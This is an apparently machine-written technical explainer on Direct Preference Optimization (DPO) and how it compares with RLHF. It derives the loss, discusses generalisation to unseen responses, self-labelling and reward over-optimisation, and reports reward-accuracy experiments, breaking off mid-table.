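# What DPO leaves open: generalisation to new data, self-labelling of unlabelled prompts, and over-optimisation

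## How DPO works and the three questions its authors left open

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. RLHF first trains a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements. It then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and fits the language model directly to these comparisons with the kind of loss used to train an ordinary classifier.

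The DPO paper appeared in May 2023. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most publicly available "aligned" models had learned only from demonstrations. Researchers needed until the autumn to find data and settings that worked, including surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β and Tülu 2, both trained with DPO, came out then, and Llama 3 Instruct later used it too. As of 2026, DPO is usually one of several training stages. The open OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines, examined in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), run supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers of models for such checkable reasoning and for agent work often skip preference training,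 according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes that stage as good at shaping taste and poor at shaping correctness.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). The model being trained is called the policy, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, the chosen $y_w$ and the rejected $y_l$.

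The pairs can be made with or without human judgement. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labellers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it and picked the better summary. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. One part of OLMo 3's DPO stage used no human judgement, taking the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, on the rule of thumb that the larger model answers better.

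People disagree about such comparisons. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so a useful model of preference has to predict a probability and not a verdict. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to chess players and sports teams. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

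$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

### The two-stage RLHF pipeline

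RLHF starts from a model that has already undergone supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In the first stage, developers build an explicit reward model. They take the fine-tuned language model, replace its output layer with a linear layer that produces a single number, and train this network $r_\phi$ to give chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the human choices under the Bradley-Terry model:

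$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

In the second stage the policy writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy:

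$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalises that movement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses close to the kind that the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because a reward model is only an estimate, and nobody has checked its scores on text unlike its training data.

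The pipeline takes a lot of compute. PPO normally trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward that a partly written response will receive, and it must generate text throughout training. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model this way took about 320 GPU-days in 2020.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO begins from the same objective, for any reward function $r$. The KL divergence is itself an average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Both terms therefore fit inside one expectation. Dividing by $\beta$ and changing the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

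$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward term can move into the denominator of the logarithm, where it becomes the product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. This product is not yet a probability distribution, since its values over all responses need not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum makes it one:

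$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

For each prompt the objective is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. If one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 1.1 when $\beta = 1$.

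This formula was known before 2023, but it is hard to use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response that the model could conceivably write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Subtracting two logarithms gives the logarithm of a ratio, so the reward is now a log-ratio of two probabilities, both of which a language model can report, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt-only term appears once with each sign and cancels:

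$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

What remains is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and choose its parameters so that the recorded preferences become as likely as possible. The log-ratio for the trainable policy is called the implicit reward:

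$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

With this abbreviation the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but it uses the implicit reward where RLHF uses the output of a separate network. The subtitle of the 2023 paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this implicit reward. Anyone who has the trained policy and the reference policy can compute it for any response, including responses outside the training data. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the log-ratio form loses no generality. Reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every family of such functions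 contains exactly one member that can be written as a log-ratio. The implicit reward therefore ranks responses to a single prompt, but this does not justify comparing its values across prompts, since the prompt-only term is gone.

### A worked example, and what one update does

If training with $\beta = 0.1$, the default setting in the 2023 paper, doubles the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference policy and halves that of the rejected one, the chosen response has an implicit reward of $0.1 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.069$ and the rejected one $-0.069$. The difference is about 0.139, and $\sigma(0.139) \approx 0.535$. A fourfold change in the relative odds of the two responses therefore moves the predicted preference from 50 percent, where every DPO run begins, to 53.5 percent.

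For the model to predict a preference of 90 percent at the same $\beta$, the odds would have to shift by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The change per token is much smaller, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the two responses have 100 tokens each and share the shift equally, the probability of each token changes by roughly a tenth.

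The gradient of the loss shows how training gets there:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it weights each pair by how wrongly the implicit reward orders it. The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair. In the example it has fallen to about 0.465, and it approaches zero for pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important. The same method without the weight produced summaries that broke down into one repeated word.

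The DPO loss takes a few lines of code. It uses four log-probabilities for each pair of responses, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference policy. The reference policy never changes, so engineers can compute its two log-probabilities once, before training starts. Lambert estimates in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this halves peak memory use. Ideally, the reference policy is the model that wrote the responses in the dataset. Where that model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a substitute on the chosen responses to narrow the gap between the reference policy and the data.

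### How far the equivalence holds

The derivation establishes that DPO and RLHF share an optimum under certain conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) state two of them in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The Bradley-Terry model must fit the preferences perfectly, and the reward in the RLHF objective must be the one that minimises the reward-model loss.

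DPO's closed-form step also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that no real language model can do this, because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. DPO instead finds the implicit reward closest to the true one that the model can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and start out equally likely, and the policy has a single parameter that can raise A's probability only by lowering B's. If most of the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises A's probability to fit them, and B, the best response, becomes less likely. The average reward ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited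 and perfectly consistent preference data. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have moved the parameter in the opposite direction. A one-parameter policy is much simpler than a modern language model, but the example shows that clean labels alone cannot guarantee the RLHF solution.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different objection, about the reference policy. The DPO loss rewards improvement relative to that policy, regardless of which response ends up more likely. Suppose, in the worked example, that the reference policy gave the rejected response ten times the probability of the chosen one. After the doubling and the halving, the rejected response is still two and a half times as likely, yet the loss has fallen by the same amount as before. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases.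 That seems too strong as a statement about the optimum, since the ideal RLHF policy can also keep the wrong order. Its log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are those of the reference policy plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$, and the sum is still negative if the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough. Their example does show that, contrary to a common reading of training curves, a falling DPO loss doesn't prove that the policy has come to favour the chosen response.

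### What each pipeline consumes

An identical optimum on paper does not make the two procedures interchangeable, because they learn from different material.

| | DPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the preference pairs | Train the policy | Train the reward model |
| Responses used to train the policy | Fixed, from the dataset | Fresh samples from the current policy |
| Prompts without any comparison | Unused | Usable, since the reward model scores the responses |
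| Networks besides the policy | Reference policy | Reference policy, reward model, value function |

The third row is easy to overlook, but it involves many prompts. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts with human rankings, while its PPO stage used a separate 31,000 with no human labels. The earlier summarisation project had 123,169 Reddit posts after filtering, and its researchers trained reward models of various sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. PPO could use any of the remaining posts as prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this material "policy training prompts" and treats it as a separate ingredient from the preference data, the algorithm and the reward model. A developer who cares about mathematics, for instance, can give PPO more mathematics problems without paying anyone to compare solutions.

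PPO thus gets feedback on responses that no labeller saw. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) counts this as an advantage over DPO, which uses only the responses in the dataset, often written by an older or entirely different model. However, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that RLHF has to assume that a reward model fitted to one collection of responses remains accurate on whatever the policy writes later. DPO has no separate reward model to make this assumption about, but its policy must still answer new prompts after training, and its only feedback comes from the pairs in its dataset.

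### The three questions

In the closing paragraph of their paper, "Limitations & Future Work", Rafailov and colleagues asked how a DPO policy generalises out of distribution (to data unlike its training data) compared with learning from an explicit reward function. Their one test of this, on news articles, suggested that DPO policies could generalise about as well as PPO policies, and they called for a more comprehensive study.

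As an example of the generalisation question, they next asked whether training with "self-labeling from the DPO policy" could make effective use of unlabelled prompts, as PPO does. The DPO derivation provides a way to do this. The policy writes two responses to a new prompt, the implicit reward scores both, and the higher-scoring response becomes the chosen one in a new preference pair for further DPO training. The two scores are comparable because the unknown prompt-only term cancels, as it does in the loss. No new human judgement is involved, so the value of the new pair depends entirely on whether the implicit reward is accurate for responses outside the original data.

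The remaining question was how reward over-optimisation appears in DPO. In RLHF, over-optimisation means that the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while people's opinion of its responses stalls or declines. An observer can measure this divergence because the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. In DPO, the reward is a function of the policy and changes with every update, so there is no fixed scorer to track. Late in training, the dialogue model's win rate (how often a judge preferred its responses to the dataset's chosen ones) declined slightly, and Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether this was a case of over-optimisation.

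The same paragraph also mentioned scale, because the experiments used models of at most six billion parameters. Developers have since settled that question by using DPO on far larger models, including Nemotron-4 340B.

The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward connects generalisation, self-labelling and over-optimisation, because the implicit reward and the policy are the same network. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that this accuracy affects both the quality of the policy and the labels that further rounds of DPO would use. It also matters for over-optimisation, because DPO training widens implicit-reward differences on the labelled pairs, but the policy improves only as long as the reward also ranks responses outside those pairs correctly.

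## Why the DPO loss does not settle the probability of unseen responses

The DPO loss contains four log-probabilities for each preference pair, all for the two responses in that pair. Other responses to the prompt matter only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If training lowers the combined probability of the recorded responses, the lost probability goes to responses outside the data, and no term in the loss determines which ones.

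Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Three of four labellers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and nobody judges $y_3$. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when the policy implies a 75 percent preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$, which requires $y_1$ to be three times as likely as $y_2$. The policies (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) all meet this requirement and have the same average loss of 0.562, although their probabilities for $y_3$ range from 0 to 0.96.

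In general, if $c_1$ labellers choose $y_1$ and $c_2$ choose $y_2$, the loss reaches its minimum where

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{c_1}{c_2}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This fixes the ratio of the two probabilities and leaves their sum open.

### The null-space argument

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, worked out the general version for a related method that they tested on simulated robot control. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, carried it over to DPO. They write the policy as a very long vector $h$ with one entry, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, for every combination of prompt and response. Preference pair number $i$ becomes a vector $q_i$ of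 the same length, with $+1$ at the chosen response, $-1$ at the rejected one and zeros elsewhere. The DPO loss is then an ordinary logistic regression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\beta\, q_i^\top h\big)$$

The vectors $q_i$ form the rows of a matrix $Q$. Any change $u$ to the policy vector for which $Qu = 0$ leaves every difference unchanged, and therefore the loss too. These changes form the null space of $Q$, which is enormous for a language model because $Q$ has far more columns than rows. The 2024 experiments used 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, so $Q$ had 92,000 rows and could constrain at most 92,000 directions. But $Q$ needs a column for every possible response, and with Llama 3's 128,000-token vocabulary, a single prompt has about $10^{51}$ possible responses of ten tokens.

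Some of these changes would break the rule that probabilities add up to 1. Proposition 1 of the 2024 paper shows that plenty of valid ones remain, under two conditions:

1. The null space contains a non-zero vector that involves only responses in the data.
2. Every prompt has at least one response that is not in the data.

The loss then has infinitely many minimisers that put probability on responses outside the data. We can construct one by starting from any minimiser and moving along a vector of the kind in the first condition, so that some recorded responses become less likely while all the differences stay the same. We then raise the log-probability of an unseen response until the probabilities sum to 1 again. This does not change the loss either, because the column of $Q$ for an unseen response contains only zeros.

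The second condition holds for practically any dataset. The first seems to hold for every dataset, because lowering the log-probabilities of all recorded responses to a prompt by the same amount never changes the difference between any two of them. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues regard the first as harder to meet and offer conflicting preferences as a way to meet it. Conflicting preferences matter for a different reason, because they give the loss a minimum at finite log-probabilities. If every labeller prefers $y_1$, widening the gap always reduces the loss a little further, and the probability of $y_2$ approaches zero. The loss still does not determine how the remaining probability is divided between $y_1$ and the unseen responses.

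Hejna and colleagues dealt with the problem in their own method by giving the rejected behaviour less weight in the loss. This breaks the tie in favour of policies that stay close to the recorded data, which the standard DPO loss does not do.

### An experiment on a small tree

The DPO loss has bad minimisers, but training may not reach one. To find out whether it does, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues built a toy problem in which a policy makes three choices in a row, with three options each time, like writing a three-word response in a language with three words. There are only 27 possible responses, so one can follow the probability of each. They first trained the policy, a small recurrent neural network, to imitate three demonstrations, and then trained it on a single preference pair made up of two of those demonstrations.

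They compared DPO with two related methods that apply different loss functions to the same difference of log-ratios. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, uses the squared error between that difference and a fixed target. SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the difference is large enough. They ran each method with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

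All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to a few sequences outside the data. In one DPO run at $\beta = 0.1$ the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, but three repetitions gave varying results, as one would expect if the loss has many solutions. Probability also drifted under IPO and SLiC, even though a finite gap satisfies their losses, so DPO's incentive to keep widening the gap cannot be the whole explanation. However, a single preference pair is a deliberately extreme case, and the experiment did not include RLHF, so it does not show whether a separate reward model would have prevented the drift.

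### A three-response counterexample

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu, Fu and colleagues, compares the two approaches directly. Its example has three responses and one preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

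If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, so a policy that answers with $y_3$ nine times out of ten and with $y_1$ otherwise has the same loss as one that always answers with $y_1$. PPO cannot produce the policy that favours $y_3$, because the optimal RLHF policy is the reference policy reweighted by the reward, and the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of zero, which reweighting cannot change.

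The example is half of the proof of Theorem 4.1, that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. For the other half, Xu and colleagues take any reward function that minimises the reward-model loss and compute its optimal policy. That policy's log-ratios reproduce the reward differences exactly, so it also minimises the DPO loss. In the October 2026 tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues repeat the example with an arbitrary probability $\alpha$ in place of 0.1. They call DPO's solution set a strict superset of RLHF's and advise against DPO when the data cover the possible responses poorly.

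### The same comparison when every response is possible

The word "proper" in the theorem depends on the zero in the first row of the table. A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so a real reference policy gives every response some probability, however small. Under such a reference policy the inclusion also runs the other way. Take any policy $\pi$ that minimises the DPO loss and gives every response a positive probability. Its implicit reward $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is then finite everywhere and fits the preference data as well as any reward function can. The optimal RLHF policy for this reward is

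$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)} = \pi(y \mid x)$$

RLHF with DPO's implicit reward returns the same policy that DPO found. Rafailov and colleagues observed in 2023 that the DPO policy is optimal for this reward, and Hejna and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their own method. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same set of solutions, as long as the reward model and the policy can represent any function and reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum.

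In the example with four labellers, the policy (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) has implicit rewards of about $-0.29$, $-1.39$ and $1.10$. A separate reward model with these scores would predict the 75 percent preference correctly, and RLHF would use it to produce the same policy, in which $y_3$ is the most likely response. A reward model with scores of 1.10, 0 and 0 would fit the labels equally well, but RLHF would then produce the policy (0.67, 0.22, 0.11). Both policies minimise the DPO loss, and nothing in the data favours either one.

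*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes that a policy can be optimal for DPO and still be arbitrary outside the data, while the RLHF objective has a specific optimum. That is correct for a fixed reward function. In practice, however, developers estimate the reward from the same incomplete comparisons, which don't determine the reward model's scores for responses that nobody compared. The difference between DPO and RLHF is then which of the many minimisers each procedure selects.

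### How fresh samples constrain unseen responses

Xu and colleagues ran a synthetic test that bears on this selection. They created eight prompts and eight responses, made a different response optimal for each prompt, and generated preference pairs that covered only some of the combinations. The policy and reward model were small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 under the reference policy to 0.23. The zero in the table cannot explain this increase, because the reference policy already gave the response a nonzero probability. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, yet PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the optimal policy. PPO also outperformed DPO in their dialogue and coding experiments.

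One possible explanation for PPO's advantage is its KL penalty. PPO estimates this penalty from responses sampled from the current policy, each of which contributes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A response with a probability of 0.23 makes up about 23 percent of the samples for its prompt, and if its reference probability is 0.11, each of those samples adds a penalty of $0.74\beta$. PPO will maintain that probability only if the reward model scores the response highly enough to outweigh the penalty. DPO also multiplies log-ratios by $\beta$, but only for responses in its dataset. The probability of any other response can double, or grow far more, without directly increasing the DPO loss.

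The KL penalty limits how far a reward error of a given size can move the policy, but it does not correct the error. In the example with four labellers, the RLHF policy that chose $y_3$ 60 percent of the time was the optimum with the penalty included.

### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turns this difference into formal guarantees. The researchers found the three-response example unsatisfactory because it assumes that people always prefer $y_1$, which implies an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model, and because it allows the learned reward to be wrong by any amount. They instead assume that the true reward is bounded, that the recorded responses come from the reference policy, and that both methods have learned a reward whose mean squared error on such responses is at most $\varepsilon$.

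The guarantees depend on coverage, which they measure by the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy, which amounts to a reference probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$ for every response. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues proved three results about the RLHF objective, the expected true reward minus the KL penalty:

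- With global coverage, the DPO policy falls short of the optimum by an amount of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
- Without global coverage, some policy that satisfies DPO's accuracy condition has an objective value of minus infinity.
- If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy stays within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference policy. Its shortfall is of order $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{loc}}$ is the local constant for that divergence and never exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$.

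The proof of the second result again uses three responses, with a reference probability of zero for $y_3$. Let $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose the implicit reward is too low by only 0.01 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Each then has $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5 percent, of its optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5 percent goes to $y_3$. This makes the KL divergence infinite, because the reference policy never produces $y_3$.

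This proof also requires a reference probability of exactly zero, but its point holds without one. If the reference probability of $y_3$ is $10^{-40}$ and its true reward is zero, the same policy gives $y_3$ an implicit reward of about 9. This large error hardly affects the average because $y_3$ has a weight of only $10^{-40}$. The objective, however, is about 0.85 below the optimum, which is 85 times the error on the two covered responses.

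RLHF avoids this outcome only because its reward model is bounded. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score, but they consider this unrealistic because it is standard practice to clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning. With scores between $-1$ and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so a response that starts at $10^{-40}$ remains below $10^{-31}$. The guarantee for RLHF is still weak in absolute terms, because the local constant can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence. The theorem shows only that RLHF's bound is no worse than DPO's and can be much better.

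Song and colleagues also tested the mechanism by adding the missing ingredient to DPO. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. The samples need no labels and no reward model. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, the method had these effects on two Pythia models, averaged over three runs:

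| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The reductions in KL divergence are large compared with the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where each method had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. HyPO's win rate remained below PPO's, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separately learned reward function may generalise better. The models are small and the experiment dates from 2024, but comparing HyPO with DPO isolates the effect of the fresh-sample penalty better than comparing DPO with PPO, which differ in many other ways.

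### Do shared parameters remove the problem?

The null-space argument assumes that each response can be adjusted independently of the others. But in a neural network, an update that makes one polite answer more likely will usually make other polite answers more likely too, so the training data also influence responses they do not contain.

An example from Song and colleagues shows how much this can change. Each response has two numerical features, which are (1, 0) for $y_1$, (½, ½) for $y_2$ and (0, 1) for $y_3$. Both the reward and the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of these features, and the data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The published version gives the features reward weights of 10 and 1, which makes the unseen $y_3$ the worst response and contradicts the conclusion that its probability should rise. The argument works if the weights are swapped, which makes the rewards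 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ then determine the difference between the two weights, and therefore how much better $y_3$ is than $y_2$. Starting from equal probabilities, DPO with $\beta = 1$ and enough data would correctly give $y_3$ a probability of about 99 percent.

They confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. The 10,000 preference pairs involved only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, while the average probability of the chosen responses fell. Song and colleagues then removed the features, giving each of 500 responses its own independent parameter, and drew preference pairs from the first 250. DPO now increased the average probability of the other 250, although the preference pairs contained no information about their rewards.

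A policy has to move some probability to unseen responses to become better than its data, so this is not a fault in itself. When parameters are shared, the network's features determine where the probability goes. The result is good if the features that separate chosen from rejected responses also track quality among unseen responses, but sharing parameters does not ensure that they do. The recurrent network in the tree experiment shared its parameters across all 27 sequences and still moved probability to the wrong ones. In Gopalan and colleagues' example of a one-parameter policy, the best response became less likely because the parameter was shared.

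With shared parameters, the two solution sets also no longer match exactly, because that result assumed that the policy and reward model can represent any function. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs cases where RLHF does better and cases where DPO does. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF finds the best policy available, while DPO can remain at the reference policy, even when it collects new comparisons during training. In another case with a restricted policy, a more expressive reward model causes RLHF to overfit, and DPO achieves a higher reward.

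## How accurately the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar responses

Once a neural network shares its parameters across responses, theory alone cannot settle whether a DPO policy or a separate reward model judges unseen responses better. Researchers can measure it, however. They start from one language model and one set of preference pairs, and train both an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on those pairs. Both then score pairs that were not in the training data, with the implicit reward as the DPO policy's score. Accuracy is the share of these $N$ pairs in which the chosen response scores higher:

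$$\text{accuracy}(r) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\, r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i}) \,\big]$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, so the missing prompt-only term does not affect it. Guessing gives 50 percent. Perfect accuracy is impossible on most human data because labellers disagree. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put the ceiling at 60 to 70 percent for the test sets of early RLHF projects. That figure is rough, since some later models exceed it, but it means a gap of three percentage points can be a sizeable part of the range between guessing and the best possible result.

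### Prompt shift and response shift

Held-out pairs from the training dataset measure accuracy in distribution. Lin and colleagues distinguish two ways that other data can differ. In a prompt shift, the prompts come from a different source. For example, a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts may have to rank summaries of news articles. In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the responses. A reward model trained on responses from 2023 chatbots may have to compare two Llama 3 responses to one of the same prompts.

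Prompt shift occurs when developers use a reward to label prompts from a new domain. Response shift is hard to avoid in RLHF because the policy's responses change during training. Prompt shift always brings response shift too, because new kinds of prompts lead to new responses.

### Three models and six datasets

Lin and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, on each of three datasets. UltraFeedback has 340,000 pairs with labels from GPT-4, HH-RLHF has 115,000 human comparisons from conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and Arena has 22,000 human comparisons from the Chatbot Arena website. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other sets, which were the two remaining training sets plus Nectar, WebGPT and OpenAI's summarisation data. These five tests mix prompt shift with response shift. The table gives accuracy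 in percent, averaged over three random seeds:

| Model | Training data | Implicit, own dataset | Explicit, own dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
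| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
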